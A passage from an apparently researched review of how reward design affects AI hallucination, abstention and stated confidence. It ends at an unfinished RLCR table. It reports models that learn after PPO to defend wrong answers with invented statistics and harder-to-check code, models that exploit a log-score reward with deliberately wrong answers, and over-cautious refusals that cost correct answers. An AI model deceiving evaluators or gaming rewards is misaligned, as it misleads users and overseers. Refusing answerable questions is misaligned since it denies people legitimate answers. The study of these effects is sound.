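Wen and colleagues ran the reading experiment with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbot answers. In the programming experiment, the reward was an automatic check that a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, which imitated how the students checked code. The table shows the results before and after PPO.

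| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so harder questions don't explain the increase. Reduced effort by evaluators doesn't explain it either, because they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after PPO, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO.

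After PPO, the models defended wrong answers more skilfully. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments occasionally switched sides halfway through. The later model argued consistently and quoted plausible but invented statistics. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

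The previous section's example assumed that raters overlook errors at a fixed rate. Wen and colleagues found that training can raise this rate. If developers then collect new comparisons of the trained model's outputs, as is common, the new reward model will learn from raters who miss even more errors.

The experiment supports the claim that feedback training makes models more confidently wrong, but not that it makes them wrong more often, since their error rate hardly changed. The models had to defend one of two answers and could not abstain. The evaluators also had little time for long passages, and a specialist with a few hours would presumably catch more errors. However, much of the feedback that companies collect comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on an answer.

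### Rewarding only correct answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how an all-or-nothing reward affects how often a model refuses to answer. They used PPO to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but rewarded only correct solutions.

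Shi and colleagues then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Some were ordinary mathematics problems rewritten to be unanswerable. For instance, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models refused 1% of the time or less after training. Training on mathematics also left the models refusing only 1% to 16% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

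Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those changed this greatly for the three larger models.

| Model | Word problems refused | Factual questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

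The figures before each arrow are for ordinary training, and those after it are for training with the unanswerable problems. The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up at least 30% of the training set. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five points or less, but it fell by up to ten on a set of only 40 competition problems.

A short calculation shows what the mixed training rewards. Suppose the model believes that a problem is unanswerable with probability $q$, and that it would solve the problem with probability $p$ if an answer exists. Answering earns $(1-q)p$ points on average and refusing earns $q$, so refusing is better when

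$$p < \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

When training includes no unanswerable problems, $q$ is zero and refusing never earns a higher expected reward than answering. If a tenth of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, refusing earns the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of solving a problem is below about 11%. A model trained on this mixture therefore learns to spot unanswerable problems and, to a small degree, to give up on hard problems that have answers.

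Shi and colleagues found that mathematical training can restore refusals on other subjects, but they did not test whether the models still answered ordinary factual questions. Every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that refused all factual questions would have scored 100% on them. The answerable questions were nearly all mathematics.

### Reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are worse than other models at noticing that a question has no answer. It used more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at a stated dose per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Asking for the weight counts as abstaining, as does saying "I don't know".

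Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics, the subject of much of their training. Doubt often appeared in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. *AbstentionBench* uses a language model to identify abstentions, and its classifications matched human labels 88% of the time.

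Both reasoning models had learned by imitating worked solutions from other models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A better test uses Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. The final stage, RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions, lowered it. On questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

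Tülu 3's results count against a blanket claim that preference training makes models bluff. The DPO stage trained on comparisons of answers, the kind of data that critics blame for overconfidence, but it mostly made the model abstain more often. The increase in bluffing came from the reward for verified correctness. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain, which also suggests that the problem is what training encourages them to say.

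Larger and newer models could still get better at judging when to abstain. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that favours abstaining on questions it usually gets wrong. On questions with no known answer, it abstained more accurately than three leading commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, though all three have far more knowledge. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

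### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's 2025 figures show the same pattern in commercial reasoning models. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document about the models' safety and limits, compares them with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people (OpenAI, 2025). The card reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate" but doesn't define the rate precisely. In the table, it is interpreted as the share of all questions answered wrongly, which fits o3's SimpleQA results, where 49% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate add up to 100%.

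| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Share correct among answers given | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Score with a one-point penalty, per 100 questions | 31 | 26 | −12 |

Compared with o1, o3 gave 12 more correct answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. It therefore scores higher than o1 if only correct answers count, but lower if each wrong answer loses a point. OpenAI says o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more true claims as well as more false ones, but that the cause needs more research. It also says smaller models such as o4-mini know less and tend to hallucinate more.

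These figures are consistent with the argument that rewarding correctness encourages guessing, but they do not establish it. OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so all the models compared had this kind of training. The difference was also smaller on SimpleQA, where the hallucination rate rose from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of alarming headlines.

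OpenAI's newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, however, abstained far more often than o4-mini in the SimpleQA comparison described earlier. OpenAI trained both reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so such training does not always produce a model that answers every question.

### The records of InstructGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that RLHF harms calibration. It compared the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were correct. The two matched closely before post-training (the stages after pretraining, including RLHF) and less closely afterwards. Accuracy barely changed, with the base model averaging 73.7% on multiple-choice questions across a range of exams and the RLHF model 74.0%. The report also provides some evidence in RLHF's defence, because post-training improved GPT-4's performance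 on measures of factuality.

These findings are compatible because calibration on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A to D, which users never see, while factuality depends on what the model writes. After RLHF, a model might put too much probability on one letter and still write fewer falsehoods, for instance because it has learned to correct false premises. The result for GPT-4 is therefore not directly comparable with the findings of Leng and colleagues, who measured the confidence that models stated in words.

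The claim that feedback training damages calibration is still common. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and says that instruction tuning and RLHF make their calibration worse. It cites the GPT-4 report for this, so it doesn't independently confirm the effect in newer models. It also attributes part of the problem to the chat format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

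The other main result in defence of feedback training is that InstructGPT invented material about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. This is strong evidence that the whole training procedure helped with such tasks, but weaker evidence for reinforcement learning in particular since, as Goldberg's readers objected, supervised fine-tuning alone did slightly better in the largest model.

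### Whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault

In a follow-up experiment, Wen and colleagues separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward. They trained their models with PPO again, but rewarded them only for choosing the correct answer or for passing every test of a program. This time correctness improved, and the evaluators' tendency to accept wrong answers rose much less than before, so PPO itself had not made the models misleading. In the reading task, the arguments became unconvincing because the reward depended only on the answer, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

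However, the same kind of reward made models stop refusing in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. It caused no such harm here because every question had an answer and the models could not abstain. A reward for correctness removes the incentive to persuade people of false answers, but it leaves the incentive to guess. Removing both incentives requires rewarding correct answers and also giving some credit for expressing doubt. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) used reinforcement learning to reward well-calibrated statements of confidence, and both calibration and accuracy improved beyond what supervised fine-tuning had achieved.

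The training algorithm may also be part of the problem. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on a reward for calibration alone, and the results stayed poor. DPO worked much better for the same purpose, and the paper suggests that GRPO itself may be a bottleneck. This is one experiment on long answers, but it raises the possibility that a sensible reward is not enough.

On balance, the evidence counts much more against particular rewards than against reinforcement learning itself, but good rewards are expensive to produce. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people who read each passage without a time limit. Developers can't do this for every question in a large training run, so they use quicker human judgements or reward models trained on them, the same signals that favoured agreement and confidence.

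## The case for cheaper ways to reduce factual errors

Besides the expense of reliable labels, reinforcement learning requires computing time for the model to write many answers to every training question and be updated on the results. The argument for cheaper methods is that making a model more cautious doesn't justify this expense, because a model trained to say "I don't know" when asked for someone's birthday still hasn't learned the date. Training on a set of written examples might teach a model which answers to withhold, or a separate program could make that choice. If the model lacks the fact, it can look it up.

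An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that models have some tendency to abstain rather than answer wrongly, even before they are trained to do so. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question several times and counted only the most common response. As the number of attempts rose, wrong answers became rarer, while correct answers and abstentions became more common. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy each almost eliminated the abstentions.

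### Fine-tuning on the limits of the model's knowledge

Schulman complained that the people who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't know which facts a model has learned. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) check this by comparing the model's answer to each training question with the correct one. If the two match, they add "I am sure" after the correct answer in the training example, and otherwise they add "I am unsure". They then fine-tune the model on these examples in the usual way. The fine-tuned model answers a user's question and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure.

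A variant replaces the training answers to questions the model can't answer with a refusal. In the version Wei and colleagues tested, the model answers each training question 256 times, and if every answer is wrong, the training answer becomes "I don't know".

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three sets of questions that have no sensible answer. Their 13-billion-parameter model refused 96% to 98% of them, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that refused everything would have scored 100%, so they also used answerable questions to measure how well the model's confidence ranked its correct answers above its wrong ones. On subjects in the training data, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, by less than one point out of 100 in five and by 17 points in the sixth.

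Wei and colleagues' results show how much the method can reduce the number of correct answers. The table gives the percentages of wrong and correct answers on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without documents from a search.

| Model and setting | Before training: wrong / correct | Ordinary fine-tuning: wrong / correct | R-Tuning: wrong / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 48.1 / 30.6 | 75.7 / 24.3 | 21.9 / 14.5 |
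| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 44.5 / 40.1 | 71.1 / 28.9 | 39.5 / 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.4 / 49.0 | 51.2 / 48.8 | 35.0 / 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 43.5 / 48.8 | 49.3 / 50.7 | 33.1 / 48.4 |

When Llama was given documents, R-Tuning removed 10 wrong answers per 100 questions and almost no correct ones. Without documents, it removed 5 wrong answers and 14 correct ones, which is worse than no training if a wrong answer loses one point.

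Wei and colleagues attribute such losses to excessive caution, but the middle column suggests a second cause. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach models to abstain, yet Llama gave 11 fewer correct answers after it. Most of Llama's loss may therefore come from imitating supplied answers, the problem Schulman described. For Qwen, excessive caution probably accounts for more than half of the loss. In another variant, the models learned from their own written reasoning instead of supplied answers. This preserved their correct answers on the questions without documents, but Qwen's errors barely fell and Llama's rose.

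Reinforcement learning with the ternary reward did better than R-Tuning on both counts. After this training, Qwen gave 9% wrong answers and 25% correct ones without documents. A plausible reason is that R-Tuning sets its labels before training starts, so they can become outdated as the model changes, whereas reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers.

### Filtering answers by confidence

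A filter gives each answer a confidence score and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the score is below a cut-off, without changing the model. The simplest score is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, which takes almost no extra computation.

Two other scores need some training on answers that people or programs have marked as right or wrong. A linear probe takes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, multiplies each by a weight, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. A classifier is a second language model that reads the question and the answer and predicts whether the answer is right.

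In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared these filters on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered questions from a set of paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. It had learned the task through reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward, and it answered 63% of the questions correctly. The last column of the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

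| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 37 points | 50% |
| Answer probability | 36 points | 72% |
| Linear probe | 10 points | 55% |
| Separate classifier | 7 points | 66% |
| A model trained with a reward for accurate confidence | 3 points | 69% |

A filter depends mainly on the last column. The probe is fairly well calibrated but would make a poor filter, because it probably gives most answers a score near 63%, which matches the model's accuracy but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Answer probability is poorly calibrated but would make a better filter. Damani and colleagues say it performs poorly because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the final words. That matters if a user reads the number, but a filter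 can compensate with a higher cut-off. On this task, answer probability took almost no extra computing and separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a model trained with reinforcement learning to state its confidence. The filters were less reliable on unfamiliar tasks.

Another score comes from asking the model the same question several times. If a share $p_j$ of the responses gives answer $j$, their entropy is

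$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

Ten identical answers to a question have an entropy of zero, a split of five, three and two gives 1.03, and ten different answers give 2.30. Counting exact wordings would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping responses that mean the same thing, usually with another language model, and then calculating the entropy across groups. It can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception.

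Zhang and colleagues compared sampling ten answers to each test question with sampling ten answers to each training question. In the second method, they marked the more uncertain half of the training questions as "unsure" and fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model ranked its answers better in all twelve comparisons and didn't need ten attempts at each new question. The comparison may slightly favour fine-tuning, because a vote among ten answers can produce only ten levels of confidence.

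Any of these scores still needs a cut-off. Conformal abstention chooses one that limits the error rate to a target $\alpha$. It requires $n$ test questions with known answers. If $W(\lambda)$ is the number of wrong answers that would pass a cut-off $\lambda$, the method takes the lowest cut-off for which

$$\frac{W(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

With 999 test questions and a target of 5%, the cut-off may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The chance that the system answers a new question wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of test questions. This guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the test questions, so a cut-off chosen using trivia questions does not guarantee the 5% limit on medical ones.

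The guarantee also does not limit how many questions the system declines. Suppose the model would answer 30% of the questions wrongly and its confidence scores are random. Conformal abstention would still meet the 5% target, but only by declining about five questions in six. A better confidence score lets the system give more correct answers at the same error rate.

The common objection that filters add computation to every query applies to some filters more than others. Answer probability and probes add very little, but Damani and colleagues note that a separate classifier means training and running two large models. Sampling ten answers instead of one takes about ten times as much computation per query. Suppose a training run has the model write 64 answers to each of 10,000 questions, or 640,000 in total. A service that samples ten answers per query would generate that many extra answers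 within about 71,000 queries. The training run also has to update the model, but a busy service would still soon use more computation on the extra samples than the training run did.

One clear advantage of filters over training is that an operator can raise the cut-off for legal questions and lower it for trivia without changing the model. However, a filter that scores whole answers can only pass or block them, so it can't remove one doubtful date from an otherwise sound biography or rewrite the sentence to express doubt.

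### Looking the fact up

Retrieval supplies knowledge the model lacks. A program searches the web or a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. In newer systems, the model writes the search queries itself and can search again if the first results are poor.

On short factual questions, web search improves accuracy by more than any change in caution could. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. Without search, o3 answered 49% correctly. The models differ, so search doesn't account for the whole gap. About 3% of the benchmark's questions or reference answers are faulty, so there is little room to improve on 95.1%. For longer answers on well-documented topics, OpenAI reports average hallucination rates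 between 0.6% and 5.7% for its models of that period with browsing on.

*HalluHard* is a harder test. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model generates two follow-up questions, making three rounds per conversation. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge samples the claims, finds their sources and checks the claims against the full text, including PDF files. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, a whole response fails if it uses a software package or function that doesn't exist. The table shows failure rates for two of the leading models of late 2025, without and with web search.

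| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved the average error rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, but each model did slightly worse with search in one field. On research questions, search removed most of the invented sources, cutting the share of claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7% for Claude and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source didn't support remained much more common, at 30% for Claude and 52% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model could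 therefore find and cite the right paper but still invent details of its contents.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Claude's 30% as incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. That overstates the result, because a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while two annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

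Later studies confirm that sources are usually real, but their estimates of how often the sources support the claims vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that commercial systems invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, checked 4,863 citations that models had given while researching open biomedical questions. Only 0.7% led nowhere. Of the rest, 15.9% pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim according to one judging model, and 10.6% according to another. One model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited a study of eye disease, which is a citation error rather than a factual one.

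*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found much higher failure rates when it tested 14 models on 130 research tasks. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

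Some of these failures may come from the evaluation method. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the writer may have meant it only for the last sentence. They also cut sources to 5,000 characters when judging relevance. If they did the same when judging support, they would have marked claims as unsupported when the evidence came after the cutoff. The decline with more searching is harder to dismiss, because links stayed valid and relevant as searching increased, but it was observed in only two models.

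Retrieval also adds a risk of intrinsic errors, because the model can misreport the documents it finds. The model must recognise when the search has not found the answer. Jeong found that some models stopped using their search tools on the hardest questions, and that blocking the tools barely changed the worst affected model's score.

Retrieved documents can even make a model less cautious. In Wei and colleagues' tests on CRAG, adding documents raised Llama's correct answers from 40% to 49%, but its wrong answers fell only from 44.5% to 43.5% because it abstained half as often. Averaged over four sets of questions, its error rate rose slightly, from 53% to 54%. Training with the ternary reward on top of retrieval cut Llama's wrong answers on CRAG to 19% and raised its correct ones to 57%. Caution alone can't explain the extra correct answers, so the model apparently also learned to use the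 documents better, which neither a filter nor more documents would have taught it.

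## Whether models can tell, and say, how likely they are to be right

A reward can train a model to be more cautious on the questions it would get wrong only if something in the model differs between those questions and the ones it would get right. Researchers have looked for this signal in the probabilities a model gives to its answers, in its internal activations, and in the confidence it states in words. These sources often disagree, and a model can contain useful information about its own reliability while stating a confidence that reflects little of it.

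### Predicting success from the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's models with up to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any fine-tuning. They had each model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability the model assigned to "true" as a measure of its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were correct much more often than its answers overall.

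Models were better at comparing options than at recognising that none was right. The largest models were well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When "none of the above" replaced the last option, accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Adding examples to the prompt didn't fix this.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they could answer it. A model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the share of correct answers became the training target. The researchers then paired new trivia questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong. In 86% of these pairs, the question it usually got right had the higher prediction. This measure, called AUROC, is the one used in the comparison of filters.

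The prediction also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

Such a predictor may only measure how hard a question is. Obscure questions are difficult for every model, so a predictor could do well without any information about the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's average prediction was about 6 points higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right. That difference is small, so much of the predictor's success probably came from recognising hard questions.

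A model's estimate of a question's difficulty is still useful for deciding when to abstain, because declining obscure questions prevents many errors. But a model that relies on this estimate will also decline some obscure questions it could have answered and get some easy-looking ones wrong.

The same paper provides evidence about the claim that RLHF destroys calibration. One of Anthropic's RLHF models was badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions, much as GPT-4 was after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this by dividing the model's raw scores for the options by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities. On a question with two options, this changes a confidence of 95% to 76% and one of 60% to 54%. The correction shrinks every confidence but keeps their order, so it could not have worked if RLHF had erased the information about which answers were more reliable.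 The same divisor worked on three different tests. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this kind of adjustment cannot repair.

### Recognising a name

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how recognising a name affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers traced how features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, influence one another. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default and lead the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question names someone familiar, "known entity" features suppress this default. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise.

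The researchers also switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model quite consistently claimed that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features influence whether the model answers.

These features respond to familiar names, though, and Anthropic found that the model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but has little other information about the person. For instance, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not co-write. When asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. A reward for well-judged abstention would have to teach the model to distinguish recognising a name from having the fact in question.

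Anthropic had already trained Claude to decline questions it can't answer, so the finding shows how such training can work, not that every model has this default. The tracing method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### What stated confidence tracks

Users of most commercial models can't see activations or probabilities, only what the model writes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines whether a model's stated confidence measures its chance of being right or something else. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know", a choice the first stage hadn't mentioned. Kumaran could then check how well the rating predicted both whether the answer was correct and whether the model would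 stand by it.

Four models that answer without written reasoning took multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA and on a science benchmark. Their stated confidence separated correct from wrong answers only weakly, with an AUROC between 51% and 68%. The probability the model gave its chosen option separated them better, at 62% to 80%. Across all the tests, which included four reasoning models, stated confidence was on average 16 points better at predicting the model's decision than at predicting whether the answer was correct. Answer probability showed no reliable difference between predicting decisions and predicting correctness.

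If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a cut-off, its confidence perfectly predicts whether it will abstain. Confidence unavoidably predicts correctness less well, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong on 40% of the answers it rates at 60%. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could explain. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision to abstain, with a median AUROC of 64%, but not correctness, at 49%. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, separately from the evidence that the answer is true.

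This test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, in which a model forms one error-prone estimate of its chance of being right, then both states it and acts on it. The errors in that estimate would also predict the model's decision, despite being unrelated to correctness. Under either explanation, the number a model states before training is a poor guide to whether it is right. A reward would only have to make the estimate more accurate under the simpler explanation, but under Kumaran's it would also have to change what the number measures, which is partly something other than the chance of being right.

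Kumaran also trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. Immediately after an answer, before any mention of abstaining, one probe could predict whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 94%. A second probe predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 66%. The decision to abstain is somewhat easier to predict because it depends only on the model and the prompt, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may not encode.

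The probe for correctness reached 53% before the model answered, far below the 86% that Kadavath and colleagues achieved from the question alone. But Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model to make the prediction, and their trivia questions ranged from easy to obscure. SimpleQA's questions are mostly obscure, so a general sense of difficulty helps much less, and with four options a model can often be right by luck. The 86% figure is therefore probably a poor guide to how well a model can judge itself on uniformly hard questions.

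Single examples also show the gap between what a model can answer and what it says it can answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the prompt first asked whether it knew the answer. After training for consistency, it gave the right answer to both prompts.

Stated confidence is still somewhat informative. In all of Kumaran's tests, models withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones. In reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than answer probability did in four of seven comparisons, apparently because these models give a high probability to whatever answer their reasoning reaches, even when the reasoning is unsound. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward models for sounding cautious or confident regardless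 of whether they are correct, though the experiments don't test this.

### Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

A developer can tie a model's stated confidence to its correctness by including that confidence in the reward calculation. The mathematics comes from forecasting, where a scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster always gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

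Some rules that look sensible are not proper. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and its penalty is the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it states 0.3, its average penalty is $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. If it states 0, its average penalty is only 0.30, so the rule encourages it to exaggerate its doubt. The Brier score, introduced in 1950 for weather forecasting, squares the distance, so a model gets its lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right.

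Damani and colleagues built the Brier score into a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

If a model with a 30% chance of being right states a confidence of 0.3, its reward is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$ when it is right and $-0.3^2 = -0.09$ when it is wrong, for an average of $0.3 \times 0.51 - 0.7 \times 0.09 = +0.09$. If it states 0.9, its reward is 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.27. An all-or-nothing reward would average 0.30 in both cases, so it does not favor either number.

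More generally, if the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being correct and lowers the reward otherwise. The first term grows with $p$, so an honest model gets the highest reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The model therefore doesn't have to trade accuracy for honesty.

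The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues used only the Brier penalty to train a model that had already learned its task, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An honest model then earns on average

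$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.3$ this comes to −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one. The same holds whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correct answers narrows this range but can't eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough to prevent the problem.

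Damani and colleagues used a guessing game to demonstrate the problem. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then had to predict the next draw and state its confidence. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, an impossible outcome, with zero confidence. After training with the Brier version, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 2 points. After training with the logarithmic version, it answered −1 to nearly everything, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

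They also trained a model with the logarithmic version on ordinary questions, and it didn't collapse. It answered 59.5% correctly, slightly less than with the Brier version. The game was designed to keep the model uncertain, and the escape route was described in its prompt, so the collapse in the game shows only that the reward permits it, not that it usually happens.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) had already used a logarithmic score in reinforcement learning. It clips the score to keep the penalty finite, but it rewards only calibration. According to Damani and colleagues, such training can preserve accuracy if the reward affects only the text about confidence, not the answer. When they tested this with the Brier score, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was just 8 points, but the AUROC was 53%, so the stated confidence barely distinguished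 right answers from wrong ones. Training the answer and the confidence together worked better.

### Results of RLCR

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, the reading task from the comparison of filters. Damani and colleagues trained one copy with GRPO on an all-or-nothing reward and another on the RLCR reward. They repeated the comparison with two other models and with mathematics problems.

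| Model and task | Accuracy: ordinary → RLCR | Calibration error: ordinary → RLCR | AUROC: ordinary → RLCR |
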